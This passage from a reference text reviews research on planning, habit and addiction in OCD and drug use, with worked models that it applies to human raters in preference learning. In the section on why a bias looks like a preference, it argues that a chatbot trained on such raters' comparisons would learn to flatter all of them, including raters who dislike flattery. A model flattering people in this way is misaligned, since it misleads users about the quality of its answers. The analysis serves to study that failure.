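The gap is larger in people with a diagnosis. In *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual*, Voon, Baek and colleagues (2015) fitted the hybrid model to 48 people with OCD and 96 healthy volunteers. The planning weight w averaged 0.22 in patients and 0.33 in volunteers, but the groups overlapped a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would have a lower w than a randomly chosen volunteer about 63% of the time.

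In a second version of the task, 30 of the patients and 53 volunteers tried to avoid losing money instead of winning it, and the patients' w was no longer detectably lower. This is hard to explain if OCD simply impairs the ability to plan. Perhaps the patients cared more about losses and so tried harder to avoid them. Medication also complicates the result, because mean w was 0.20 in patients taking antidepressants and 0.26 in those who were not, and only the medicated group differed clearly from the volunteers. Patients were not randomly assigned to medication, so it may not be the cause. Several of the group differences were also not significant in an analysis of choices without the hybrid model.

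Compulsive symptoms may predict weaker planning better than a diagnosis does. In *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019) tested 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Planning did not differ reliably between patients with and without OCD, but it was weaker in those who reported more compulsions, whatever their diagnosis. Obsessive thoughts formed a separate dimension in this sample that was unrelated to planning. The online study had grouped compulsive acts and intrusive thoughts together, so the acts may account for most of its result.

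If weak planning were an inherited risk for OCD, healthy siblings of patients should show some of it too. *Fronto-striatal structures related with model-based control as an endophenotype for obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Kasal, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2021) compared 32 patients, 27 siblings and 31 unrelated controls. As predicted, patients had the lowest values of w and controls the highest, but no two groups differed significantly. Reaction times after a rare transition, where slowing is a sign of planning, slowed by 106 milliseconds in siblings, 71 in controls and 46 in patients. By that measure the siblings understood the task best, which doesn't fit the idea of a shared deficit.

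Evidence from adolescents also fits poorly with a simple causal account in which poor planning lets compulsions develop. In *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control*, Vaghi, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020) tested 569 people aged 14 to 24 twice, about 18 months apart. Compulsivity and planning correlated at −0.11 the first time and −0.18 the second. People who were more compulsive at the first test improved less at planning by the second, but weak planning at the first test did not predict a later rise in compulsivity. Because planning scores based on choices alone are unreliable, the true correlations may be somewhat stronger.

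### Weak planning and strong habit

Weaker planning in compulsive people does not establish that they have stronger habits. The model-free score b1 was unrelated to any of the symptoms in both online experiments, but b1 is a poor measure of habit. Gillan and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not seem to capture the slow learning of habits, and that researchers still need a measure that does.

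Other findings are mixed on whether compulsion also involves stronger habits. In Voon and colleagues' study, patients had higher model-free scores as well as lower planning scores when playing for rewards. In a simpler learning task, they also tended to repeat their last choice after both wins and losses, which looks more like habit. But Gillan's 285 patients also did a card-sorting test in which a hidden rule changes without warning, and the more compulsive patients made more errors overall but not detectably more errors from persisting with the old rule.

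In *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026), 179 people who checked their phones compulsively, binged, or had compulsions typical of OCD answered questions three times a day for six weeks. Urges predicted how much time they would spend on the compulsion five hours later, but obsessive thoughts and anxiety did not. The researchers take this as a sign of habit, but the effect was small, and a person can also have an urge to do something because they expect it to help. Among the 143 participants who also played a version of the two-step task, planning was unrelated to the compulsions they reported, but 143 people may be too few to detect an effect as small as the one in the online studies.

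A low planning score has several possible causes besides habit, including a poor grasp of how the task works. Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, recorded the brain activity of 192 people with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) while they played. On average, players took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond after a rare transition. More compulsive players slowed down less, and one of their brain rhythms differed less between rare and common transitions. The researchers found the same pattern of reaction times when they reanalysed data from the 1,413 crowdworkers. More compulsive players seem to have had a weaker sense of which screen to expect, which would make it harder to plan. In the EEG data, they also showed a weaker brain signal associated with cognitive control when making the first choice,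 so a poor grasp of the task may not fully explain their low planning scores.

This evidence bears on the dispute about whether w measures anything more than misunderstanding of the rules. All the crowdworkers had to pass a three-question test on the rules before starting, though they could reread the instructions and retake it as often as they needed. Passing shows that a person understood the rules at that moment, but not that they kept them in mind for 200 trials.

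Working memory may also matter. When Kasal and colleagues adjusted for working memory and mental speed, the ordered trend in w was no longer significant. Gillan and colleagues controlled for IQ but did not measure working memory.

Inattention is a more serious possibility because it can affect both the questionnaires and the task. Most people report few compulsive symptoms, so someone who clicks at random will appear unusually compulsive and will also show little planning. Suppose that 5% of a sample behaved this way, scoring two standard deviations above everyone else on symptoms and one below on planning. The correlation across the sample would be about −0.09, close to the correlations researchers find, even if compulsivity and planning were otherwise unrelated.

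To guard against careless responding, Gillan and colleagues excluded about 15% of participants, for reasons such as pressing the same key almost every time, missing many trials or failing a question that told them which answer to pick. Only six people failed that question, but a single item catches only some careless respondents. Inattention to questionnaires can't explain the gap in Voon's study, where psychiatrists confirmed the diagnoses. Inattention probably doesn't account for the whole relationship between compulsive symptoms and weaker planning, but it could account for part of an effect this small.

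Some recent work does not fit the idea of a weak planning system. Ding found more model-free behaviour in people with strong obsessive-compulsive tendencies, but attributes it to an unusually strong brain response to errors in the planning system's predictions. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, highly compulsive people with a stronger brain signal of planning gave in to more of their desires in daily life. The two-step task can also miss real differences in planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* describes patients with brain damage who planned poorly in a board game, but the two-step task revealed no planning in either the patients or the healthy controls.

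### What a more compulsive rater might do

Weak planning and strong habit produce different errors, so the distinction matters for preference learning. The comparison below is original to this reference. It assumes that the 17% figure, which comes from a gambling game, also applies to annotation, which nobody has tested.

In the previous section's example, the caching rater's rubric stopped rewarding length. Before the change, the current rubric contributed 0.98 to this rater's log-odds and the cached values contributed 0.41. The online studies suggest that a more compulsive rater might give the current rubric 17% less weight and the cached values the same weight as before. Alternatively, the cached values might gain the weight that the current rubric loses, which is closer to what Voon and colleagues found for rewards.

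| Rater | Chooses longer answer before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original caching rater | 80% | 60% |
| Weaker planning, same cached values | 77% | 60% |
| Weaker planning, stronger cached values | 80% | 64% |

The rater with weaker planning alone favors the old rubric no more than the original rater does. While the rubric stays the same, their labels resemble those of a rater whose beta is about 12% lower, so the ordinary Boltzmann rule describes them well. Only the rater with stronger cached values makes more of the systematic error that a lower beta can't account for. Reliably distinguishing 64% from 60% would take more than 2,000 comparisons from each rater after the rubric changes, and feedback would probably alter the cached values during that time.

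The link with compulsivity therefore gives a developer little reason to add a symptom score to a rater model. The link would be even less useful for identifying individual raters with OCD. Suppose a developer could measure w as well as Voon and colleagues did, and flagged every rater below the patients' average of 0.22. Among 1,000 raters, about 30 would have OCD. The rule would flag 15 of them and about 320 of the other 970, so more than 95% of the flagged raters would not have the disorder.

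Inferring symptoms from labels would also raise a privacy problem. The crowdworkers in Gillan's study agreed to answer questions about their mental health for research, and the research team did not know who they were. Annotators have agreed only to compare chatbot answers, and the company that pays them may know their names and decide whether they get more work. A wrong guess about an annotator's health could do as much harm as a correct one. More data, such as response times collected over months, might make the guesses more accurate but also more intrusive.

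A developer can correct for habit without making such guesses. Habit affects the reward model by making a rater's labels follow an old rubric or a previous answer. The developer can use the labels and the dates of rubric changes to estimate how closely they do so, without knowing why.

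## Addiction as a fault in the learning signal

A caching rater who keeps choosing long answers under a new rubric relies on values that were once correct, and feedback under the new rubric would eventually fix them. In some theories of addiction, the feedback itself is distorted, so each further experience makes the stored value more wrong. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled this distortion by adding one term to the prediction error.

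### An error that learning cannot cancel

Ordinary learning stops once a person fully expects a reward, because the prediction error has fallen to zero. Similarly, brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire in a burst after an unexpected reward and stop responding to the reward once an earlier cue predicts it. Many researchers therefore think the burst carries the prediction error. Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine chemically. Redish reasoned that such a drug would produce a positive error on every use, even in someone who knows exactly what to expect.

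Leaving out delays, the rule for a drug is

prediction error = max(R − V + D, D)

Here R is the reward the drug really gives, V is its stored value, and D is the extra dopamine signal. The error is the larger of the two quantities in brackets, so it never falls below D.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, R is 1 and D is 0.5. The first use has an error of 1.5 and raises the stored value from 0 to 0.15. By the eleventh use the stored value has passed 1, the drug's actual worth, but the error stays at 0.5, so each further use adds 0.05. The stored value of an ordinary reward of 1 levels off at 1. The last column of the table gives the chance that a user with a beta of 1 takes the drug when the alternative is an ordinary reward worth 2.

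| Number of uses | Stored value of an ordinary reward | Stored value of the drug | Chance of choosing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 73% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 97% |

After 100 uses, this person almost always picks the option worth half as much. A Boltzmann-rational chooser would pick it less than half the time at any beta above zero.

The stored value grows without limit only because the error cannot fall below a set minimum. If the error were R − V + D, it would reach zero once the stored value reached R + D, or 1.5 in this example, and the user would overvalue the drug by a fixed amount. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit, because the body adapts to drugs. In a variant where each use weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%, all values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar.

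Redish's own simulations used a much smaller D, 0.025, alongside a real reward of 1. Early use then comes from the real reward, and the compulsion builds up slowly. The model doesn't need to assume that the brain becomes more sensitive to the drug. The simulated users chose the drug less often when the alternative was better, although this sensitivity declined with experience. A cost of 0.2 cut choices of an ordinary reward by about 30%, but choices of the drug by only about 16%. Economists call such a weak response to price inelastic demand, and it is common in drug use.

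### Tests in rats

Redish's most distinctive prediction is that drug cues should escape blocking. In blocking, if a tone already predicts food and an experimenter adds a light, an animal learns little about the light, because the tone has already brought the prediction error to zero. With a drug instead of food, and the numbers above, the error after a fully learned tone is still 0.5, so the light would gain 0.05 in value at every pairing.

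Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues suspected that cocaine was the wrong drug to use. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and can even reduce firing in the cells that release it, whereas nicotine increases burst firing in those cells.

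The researchers started with 134 male rats and gave them either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten daily sessions, some rats received the reward together with a first cue, a tone or a light, while others received the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more sessions, a second cue accompanied the reward for every rat. They then gave the rats two levers, one of which switched on the second cue. A rat that had come to value this cue should make more than half of its presses on that lever.

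The food rats showed blocking. Those that had already learned to expect food from the first cue made 59% of their presses on the second cue's lever, compared with 69% for the others. The nicotine rats showed no sign of blocking, with corresponding figures of 57% and 55%.

The nicotine result is weaker than it looks. Blocking can only be detected if rats learn the second cue when no earlier cue interferes, and the nicotine rats in that condition did not clearly learn it, since 55% was not reliably above chance. The direct test of whether nicotine and food differed gave p = 0.08.

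Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven nicotine rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In eight food rats selected the same way, the percentage dropped significantly, from 92% to 66%. But with only seven nicotine rats, a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. Animals chosen for an extreme score on one test also tend to score less extremely on another, which could account for part of the drop in the food group.

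Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested a different prediction. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. In Redish's model, even a small dose produces a positive error, so the remaining lever should have gained value, but the results did not fit this prediction.

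Redish replies in the 2021 chapter *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that most animals and people who take drugs never become addicted. The model might then describe only a vulnerable minority, which an average over all the rats would hide. Jaffe's high responders fit this reading, as does the finding that some rats, but not most, go to excessive lengths for cocaine. The reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because an experimenter would have to identify the vulnerable animals before the test rather than from their results.

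A third prediction has more support. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts an ordinary reward, dopamine surges at the cue but no longer at the reward, while with a drug it should surge at both. Researchers have observed both surges in rats given cocaine, although they appear in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. This supports the idea that a drug adds its own signal, but it doesn't establish that the signal raises stored values. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, also cites evidence that mice lacking dopamine still come to prefer cocaine, so dopamine can't be the whole explanation.

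### Rival explanations

Homeostatic models treat drug use as an attempt to keep something in the body at a steady level. Manu describes experiments by Norman and Tsibulsky in which rats sought cocaine only while the amount in their bodies lay between a threshold for starting and a higher one for satiety. When the experimenters increased the dose, the rats waited longer before taking the next, which a high stored value alone would not explain. But a simple theory of drug levels doesn't explain why rats can seek a drug more eagerly after weeks of abstinence, when none is left in their bodies.

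Relapse is also a problem for Redish's model. In most models based on stored values, learning and unlearning follow the same rule, so the value of an action should decline once it is no longer rewarded. In *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024) propose that people sort their experiences into hidden situations, or latent causes, and keep separate associations for each. If the drug becomes less rewarding, a user may infer that a new situation has begun and learn new values for it, while the old values stay intact. A drug-related cue or a stressful event can later lead the user to infer that the old situation has returned, which brings back the old values. The paper draws together earlier findings and illustrates them with simulations. It shows how relapse could arise, but is not yet strong evidence that it does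 arise this way.

Redish has also moved towards a broader view. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as a malfunction of a decision-making system that can fail in several ways, including in planning. A teenager may smoke because of a mistaken belief that it impresses people, and someone who robs a shop to buy drugs is acting on a plan rather than a well-practised habit.

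The best evidence for several systems comes from testing rats' preferences in two ways. When each dose requires more lever presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. When the same rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, most pick saccharin. Redish suggests that the first test probably measures stored values and the second measures planning. If he is right, there may be no single ranking of the two rewards for an observer to discover. It would also be risky to assume that an annotator's numerical ratings and pairwise choices measure the same thing.

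### Choosing drugs on purpose

Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, challenges the idea that addicted people have lost the ability to act on their goals. On this account, they choose drugs because they expect large benefits from them, especially relief from distress.

Part of the case comes from devaluation tests in people. In a typical test, smokers learn which key earns tobacco points and which earns chocolate points. The experimenter then reduces the value of tobacco, for instance by letting them smoke until they have had enough, and checks whether they still press the tobacco key when the screen no longer shows what they earn. Hogarth counts 11 tests of this general kind in drug users. In eight, neither drug use nor more severe dependence made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the other three, the users who seemed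 habitual also had a poorer grasp of which response each picture called for, so they may have been inattentive rather than habitual, a problem that also affects the link between compulsivity and planning.

The animal evidence for habit is stronger. Hogarth accepts that in four experiments, rats kept working for a devalued drug but not for a devalued food. But rats that can choose between two levers for different rewards usually remain sensitive to devaluation, and drug users' lives are more like that situation than like a cage with one lever. The habit also fades quickly once the rat receives the devalued drug again, and a person who keeps using a drug would keep receiving it.

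Negative mood can reverse the devaluation of a drug by satiety. In *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking favouring an incentive learning account* (2015), smokers first smoked until they had had enough. Those whose mood the researchers then improved chose tobacco less often than before, while those whose mood worsened chose it more often. The choices of the group whose mood worsened changed before they received any more tobacco, which suggests that distress had raised the value they expected from it. In a later experiment, reading negative statements made drinkers choose alcohol more often, but only if they had reported drinking to cope.

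Hogarth has better evidence that addicted people can choose according to goals than that distress makes them addicted. Most of the studies linking coping motives to dependence measured both at the same time, so they can't establish which came first. Many experiments also failed to find that more dependent drinkers respond more strongly to a bad mood.

Researchers still disagree about the role of habit in addiction. Ersche (2024) defends the role of compulsion in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. They see no general loss of goal-directed control in addicted people, but argue that drug use itself can become a habit, meaning a bias towards the drug in certain circumstances, such as stress. They point to people with alcohol problems who automatically tend to approach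 alcohol and can change this tendency with intensive training.

### Addiction as a preference

Economists have gone further than Hogarth and modelled addiction as a rational choice. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) describe a person who weighs present and future consequences and still becomes addicted. Their main assumption is that past use makes present use more valuable, so small differences in consumption can grow until one person uses heavily and another abstains. They also derive binges, quitting "cold turkey", and a stronger response to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. Much of what looks like lost control is therefore compatible with a stable preference.

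Redish and the economists can therefore draw opposite conclusions about what a person wants when that person uses more and more of a drug despite worsening consequences. In Redish's model, the drug's stored value exceeds its real worth, and the person would be better off using less. In the economic model, the rising value is real, and stopping the person would do harm.

In 2004 Redish proposed testing the learning model against rational addiction by looking at how users respond to price. The learning model implies that users become less sensitive to price with experience, while rational addiction, on Redish's reading, implies ordinary sensitivity. But Redish's 2021 chapter attributes growing insensitivity to Becker and Murphy's theory as well, so the test no longer seems to separate the two. Evidence about behaviour can rule out particular versions of either theory, but it is much harder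 to rule out the whole idea that people choose what they prefer, because a theorist can usually change the preference to fit the behaviour.

### Why a bias looks like a preference

The same difficulty arises with raters, and a short proof makes it precise. The rater model below is original to this reference and uses the bounded version of Redish's equation, in which the stored value settles at R + D.

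Suppose some feature of a response makes it feel better than it is. Flattery will serve as the example. Let r(x) be the rater's reward for response x, f(x) the amount of flattery in it, and D the strength of the bias. The rater compares felt values, where

felt value of x = r(x) + D × f(x)

and chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × [r(A) + D × f(A) − r(B) − D × f(B)]))

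A second rater could have the same beta and no bias, but actually value flattery, with reward r*(x) = r(x) + D × f(x). Because this rater has no bias, the felt value of x equals r*(x), which is also the first rater's felt value. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives both raters the same probability of choosing A over B for any pair of responses. Any other rule that depends only on felt values would give the same result.

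Raters other than these two are also possible, because any division of the total weight on flattery between reward and bias predicts the same choices. Suppose beta is 1, a flattering answer has a quality of 1 and one unit of flattery, and a plain answer has a quality of 2 and no flattery.

| Rater | Reward per unit of flattery | Bias D | Better answer by the rater's own reward | Chance of choosing the flattering answer |
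|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes flattery | −1 | 2.5 | Plain | 62% |
| Doesn't care about it | 0 | 1.5 | Plain | 62% |
| Likes it | 1.5 | 0 | Flattering | 62% |

With enough varied comparisons, a developer can estimate the total weight of 1.5 precisely, provided that flattery and quality don't always go together. But no number of comparisons can show how much of that weight is reward and how much is bias. A standard reward model counts all of it as reward, so a chatbot trained with that model would learn to flatter all three raters, including the one who dislikes flattery.

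This ambiguity affects which answer counts as better for the rater, unlike the ambiguity between beta and the size of the reward difference. One biased feature is enough to cause the problem, though an impossibility theorem extends it to every kind of planner.

Suppose a rater's total weight on flattery increases from 0.5 to 1.5 over several months. The increase might be a growing bias, since the stored value in Redish's original model rises with each use, or it might be a taste that develops with exposure, as in Becker and Murphy's theory. If a developer assumes that the rater's real preferences are constant, the increase of 1 must be bias. Even then, the comparisons don't determine how much of the initial 0.5 was bias.

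The model borrows Redish's mathematics but not the biology. Nicotine acts chemically on dopamine cells, and there is no comparable reason to think that a compliment produces an error that learning can't cancel. In Redish's rule, D is zero for an ordinary pleasure. People can become addicted to gambling without any drug, but Redish and colleagues explained that with a different mechanism, in which players learn from their wins and treat their losses as belonging to a different situation. The proof applies to any feature that raises felt value by a fixed amount, for whatever reason, but whether flattery does this to annotators is an open question.

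### Evidence from outside the comparisons

To separate bias from reward, a developer needs a second source of evidence that the bias affects differently. Addiction research suggests that people's stated preferences could be one. People who keep using a drug often say they want to stop, and Redish's 2021 chapter treats continued use against stated preferences as one of the usual signs of addiction. A rater or user could likewise report that they regret choosing a flattering answer.

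Regret can be evidence that a choice was biased only if the person has learned nothing new since making it. Someone who lost money by following flattering advice about a business plan may regret the choice because the advice was wrong, even if they judged the advice without bias at the time. People may also say they dislike flattery because they are embarrassed to admit they like it.

Commitment choices provide evidence that is harder to fake, especially if people must give something up to make them. A developer could offer users a setting that removes flattery from all future answers and can't be reversed for a month. In a common model of how people discount delayed rewards, the present value of a reward is its size divided by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 5 available now is worth 5, while a reward of 10 in four days is worth only 2. Ten days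 earlier, the larger reward would have been worth more, at 0.67 compared with 0.45. A person who foresees this reversal has a reason to remove the tempting option in advance. Flattery could work similarly, since it pleases at once while the benefits of honest criticism arrive later.

The rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model discounts future rewards in a way that never reverses their preferences, so they have no reason to pay for a restriction. If a user does pay for one, that is evidence against the view that every choice reveals a stable preference. Declining to pay is weaker evidence for that view, because the user may not expect to be tempted.

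Later judgements are the easiest evidence to collect. A developer could show raters the same pairs a week afterwards, or ask them to judge answers written for somebody else, where flattery has less effect. Suppose the total weight on flattery, relative to the weight on quality so that a change in beta doesn't matter, is 1.5 at first and 0.4 a week later. If the later judgement is free of bias, the rater likes flattery a little, with a reward of 0.4 per unit, and the original bias was 1.1. If half of the bias remains after a week, the original bias was 2.2 and the reward is −0.7, so the rater dislikes flattery. The second judgement therefore narrows the possibilities only if the developer assumes something about how much bias remains.

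Hogarth's work is a reason not to assume the later judgement is always better. A distressed person who chooses a comforting answer may be choosing what helps at that moment, and the same person may undervalue comfort a week later when calm. The smokers in the mood experiment were no less goal-directed when they felt worse, since their goal was relief. A developer who discards the first judgement as biased would be deciding that the rater's preferences when calm count for more than their preferences when distressed, and comparing the answers cannot justify that decision.

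## Habit as repetition without value

A caching rater and the drug user in Redish's model both act on stored values, so their behaviour depends on past reward, even when those values are outdated or inflated. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that a habit needs no stored value. On their account, a person repeats an action because they have done it before, whether or not it was ever rewarded. A rater with such a habit could label very consistently while revealing little about what they want.

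### The objection to cached values

Collingwood (2025) explains in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* that the laboratory definition of habit conflicts with the usual mathematical one, model-free control. A habit in the laboratory sense doesn't depend on its outcome, but model-free control does, even if it adjusts slowly.

The conflict appears in a test called contingency degradation, in which the experimenter breaks the link between an action and its reward, for instance by making each lever press delay the food. A model-free learner should learn that pressing has become less rewarding than waiting, and stop, but animals with a habit tend to keep pressing. Miller and colleagues restate this problem, which Dezfouli and Balleine had raised earlier.

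Another argument for treating habit as repetition without value comes from neuroscience. Damage to different parts of the dorsal striatum selectively impairs either habits or goal-directed actions. Nobody has found an equally clear separation between model-free and model-based signals, and in some studies model-free scores were unrelated to how strongly people formed habits.

### A habit learned from choices alone

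Miller and colleagues give each action a habit strength between 0 and 1. After every choice, the strengths change by

new strength = old strength + rate × (a − old strength)

where a is 1 for the action the person chose and 0 for every other action. The chosen action therefore moves towards 1 and the rest move towards 0. The rule has the same form as the delta rule, but reward does not appear in it. The term in brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the person did and what the habit predicted. At a rate of 0.1, ten repetitions raise a strength from 0 to 0.65.

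The table compares this rule with a cached value that has the same learning rate, for a lever press that at first always earns a reward of 1.

| What happens | Cached value of pressing | Habit strength of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rewarded presses | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 10 more presses, all unrewarded | 0.35 | 0.998 |
| 10 occasions of doing something else | 0.35 | 0.35 |

While every press earns the reward, the cached value and the habit strength are identical, so nobody could tell from the training period which one was making the animal press. They diverge when the reward stops. Unrewarded presses lower the cached value but slightly strengthen the habit, which weakens only when the animal does something else.

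Something has to make the animal do something else, and in the model that is a goal-directed controller. It estimates how much reward each action brings, and it tracks different kinds of reward separately, so it can mark down an action as soon as the food it earns has lost its value. A third component, the arbiter, combines the two:

drive towards an action = u × β_h × habit strength + (1 − u) × β_g × expected reward

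Here u is the weight on habit, and β_h and β_g set the scale of each part. The drives then go into a softmax, as in the two-step model. The weight itself changes with experience:

u = 1 / (1 + exp(c_g × g − c_h × h − c_0))

Here g measures how much the expected reward differs between actions, h measures how much habit strength differs between them, and c_g, c_h and c_0 are constants. Habit therefore gains weight when one action has become dominant and loses weight when the choice of action greatly affects the reward.

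Suppose both scales are 3, and u is 0.3 after 5 presses and 0.98 after 50. Doing nothing is worth 0 and has no habit strength. The experimenter then poisons the food, so its value falls from 1 to −1. After 5 presses, the drive to press is 0.3 × 3 × 0.41 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.73, and the animal presses 15% of the time. After 50 presses, the drive is 2.87 and it presses 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Adams found the same pattern in moderately and extensively trained rats.

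Contingency degradation works similarly. The goal-directed controller learns that pressing no longer helps, but that controller has little weight in a well-trained animal, and the missing food does not change the habit.

The model also explains an effect of reinforcement schedules, the rules that determine when an action is rewarded. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, food arrives for the first press after some time has passed, so extra presses bring almost no extra food. Expected reward then depends little on what the animal does, so g is small and the weight shifts to habit. Animals do form habits more readily when the intervals are unpredictable. The update rule also produces perseveration, because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The repetition bonus in the two-step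 model is the special case of this rule with a rate of 1, in which only the last choice counts.

Miller and colleagues built their model to reproduce other researchers' published findings, and it has enough adjustable constants to make that fairly easy. Collingwood offers a more independent test, using recordings of dopamine in the tail of the striatum in mice. Action prediction errors described those signals better than reward prediction errors did. This supports the idea that the brain computes action prediction errors somewhere, but it doesn't show how much human choice depends on them.

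### Working memory and a slow habit

Collins (2025) looked for value-free habit in people in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*. Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including 300 people aged 8 to 30 and 49 patients with schizophrenia. In each block of the task, people saw a set of pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times, and in six of the datasets the feedback was always truthful.

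The main variable was set size, the number of pictures in a block, which ranged from two to six. People performed almost perfectly after a few tries with two pictures, but improved gradually with six. Earlier models explained this with two processes. Working memory stores the latest result for each picture immediately, but it holds only a few items and loses them quickly. A slower process, which researchers took to be model-free learning by the delta rule, helps when the set is too large for working memory.

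Collins tested that explanation by looking at errors. Each picture has one correct key and two wrong ones. Someone who learns from failure should avoid a wrong key they have already tried, so their errors should tend to be on the wrong key they have pressed less often. For every error, Collins counted how many times the person had previously pressed each of the two wrong keys for that picture.

In small sets, people clearly avoided their old errors. This tendency weakened as the sets grew, and it disappeared at six pictures in four of the five datasets that included sets that large. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, and people were more likely to repeat an old error than to make the less familiar one. More random choice in large sets can't explain this, because enough randomness to hide the tendency would have made people far less accurate than they were.

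Models that combined working memory with value learning could not reproduce the pattern. Even when Collins assumed that the slow process learned nothing from failures, working memory still contributed enough in large sets for the simulated players to avoid old errors. The slow process therefore had to make people more likely to repeat their errors.

Collins then let the model treat a wrong answer as having a subjective value between 0 and 1. The model fit best with that value fixed at 1, the same as for a correct answer. Suppose a key starts with a strength of one third, the learning rate is 0.1, and the person wrongly presses it three times for the same picture. A value learner's estimate falls to 0.24, while the habit strength rises to 0.51. In the best-fitting model, an error can strengthen the habit less than a correct answer does, but never weakens it.

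Working memory, which does the correcting, has full influence until the set exceeds the person's capacity. Its influence then falls in proportion, so someone who can hold three pictures relies on it half as much with six. This combination of working memory and habit fitted best in all six datasets with truthful feedback. It also fitted best in the seventh, where 34 people received feedback that was correct only 92% or 77% of the time and averaging over many rewards should have been more useful.

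These results are strong evidence against a standard value learner in this task, since Collins tried many versions, including ones with forgetting or a fixed preference for particular keys. They are weaker evidence that people never learn values, because a model with all three processes fitted less well but could also reproduce the errors, so Collins does not rule it out. In other studies, which tested people later and without feedback, choices did seem to reflect gradual value learning. All seven datasets also come from variants of one task, in which people respond within about a second and a half.

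### How repetition imitates value

Researchers can mistake a process that ignores reward for one that learns from it. Collins shows this by simulating a two-armed bandit, a game with two options, one of which pays with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The simulated player had a working memory that kept only the last reward from each option, and a habit that strengthened whichever option the player chose. Each game lasted 20 or 50 trials.

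Without memory, choices based on habit alone were at chance for every value of p, because habit could not identify the better option. When memory guided some of the choices, the player took the better option more often, and each such choice strengthened the habit of taking it. The habit's own preferences then resembled those of a value learner, favouring the better option more strongly as p increased. Collins found this even when memory had only half the weight.

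The habit in this simulation contains no estimate of what either option pays. A researcher who fits a value-learning model to the choices will still get plausible values in roughly the right order. These values will be least reliable where memory once favoured an option for a poor reason, or where the payouts have since changed. Researchers also cannot run the error analysis on a two-option game or on pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, because each has only one wrong answer to repeat.

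Repetition can distort other estimates too. Collins notes that perseveration can be mistaken for unequal learning from gains and losses. Suppose a win raises a person's inclination to choose an option again by 0.2, a loss lowers it by 0.2, and choosing the option raises it by 0.1 either way. The total change is +0.3 after a win and −0.1 after a loss. A researcher using a model without a repetition term would conclude that this person learns three times as much from gains as from losses, and might describe them as an optimist, when the person learns equally from both and tends to repeat choices.

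### How hard it is to show a habit in people

Most attempts to create habits in the laboratory by making people repeat an action have failed, though this should be easy if repetition alone builds habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that compared brief with extended training and then devalued an outcome. In one, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. Extended training did not make people more likely to continue with the useless response in any of the five experiments.

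Two of the experiments repeated a study of 31 people who pressed keys for snacks, the only earlier study to have produced a human habit by overtraining. In the first repetition, people pressed about 1,900 times on average over one day of training, or about 8,600 times over three days. The experimenters then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack by similar amounts, and the data were about four times as likely if the amount of training had no effect as if it had one. The second repetition gave much the same result.

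Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had no more success with another test, contingency degradation, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. According to *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), an experimenter may also mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit if they don't reduce the value of an outcome enough, because the person still wants what they are working for.

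*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) suggests that people do form habits but usually override them before responding. Its 22 participants practised pressing one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. Responding at their own pace, participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so by the usual standards they had no habit.

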